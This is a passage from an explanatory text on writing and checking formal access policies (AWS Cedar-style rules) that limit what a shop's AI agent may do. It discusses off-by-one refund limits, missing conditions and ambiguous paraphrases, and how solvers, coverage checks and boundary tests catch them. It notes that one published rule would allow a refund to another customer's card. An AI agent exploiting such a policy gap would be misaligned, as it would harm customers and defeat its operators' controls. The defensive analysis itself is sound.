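| An edit makes the policy looser | A ban on discounts for limited-edition products now covers only orders of more than 200 items | A solver, if a person recognizes that the change is unwanted |
| The rule omits a restriction | A policy fixed which payment the agent could edit, but not the new recipient | A person, or a solver if someone states the missing requirement |

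The solver's check for impossible conditions is more valuable for `forbid` rules than for `permit` rules. A `forbid` rule whose condition can never be true blocks nothing, so nobody may notice the mistake until an attack succeeds. The same mistake in a `permit` rule only blocks the agent, and someone will soon notice.

No solver can tell from a policy alone whether a consistent rule expresses what was intended. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a rule that limits refunds to $500 or less, but the printed policy requires the amount to be less than 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The rule is still valid, can apply, doesn't always apply and conflicts with nothing.

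Agent-C's published rules have similar gaps. The shop's policy lets customers identify themselves by e-mail address or by name and zip code, but the published rule accepts only the e-mail address. Another policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card in the customer's account. The formal version accepts any payment method whose name contains `gift_card`, so it would allow a refund to another customer's card, though the refund tool might still reject it. Kamath and colleagues call this version a faithful translation, which suggests that even specialists can easily overlook a missing condition.

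Sometimes the English is unclear to begin with. AWS paraphrases one of its Cedar rules as allowing bulk discounts except for limited-edition or seasonal products. The rule refuses the discount for the whole order if the order contains even one such product, but a reader of the paraphrase could think that only those products lose the discount. AWS says non-technical auditors can understand the rule, but cites no test of that claim.

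Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking translated rules to see whether every requirement in the prose has at least one formal rule and whether the prose justifies every formal rule. The first check would catch a forgotten requirement but could miss the error in the refund limit, because a rule for that requirement exists. The second might catch the error, but only if the person or model comparing the rule with the prose notices the difference between "less than" and "at most".

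As with the chess contract, testing a specific case exactly at the limit is more reliable, and a refund of $500 would reveal the mistake in AWS's example. Someone other than the model that wrote the rule should decide the right answer, since a model that has misread the prose may repeat the error in the test.
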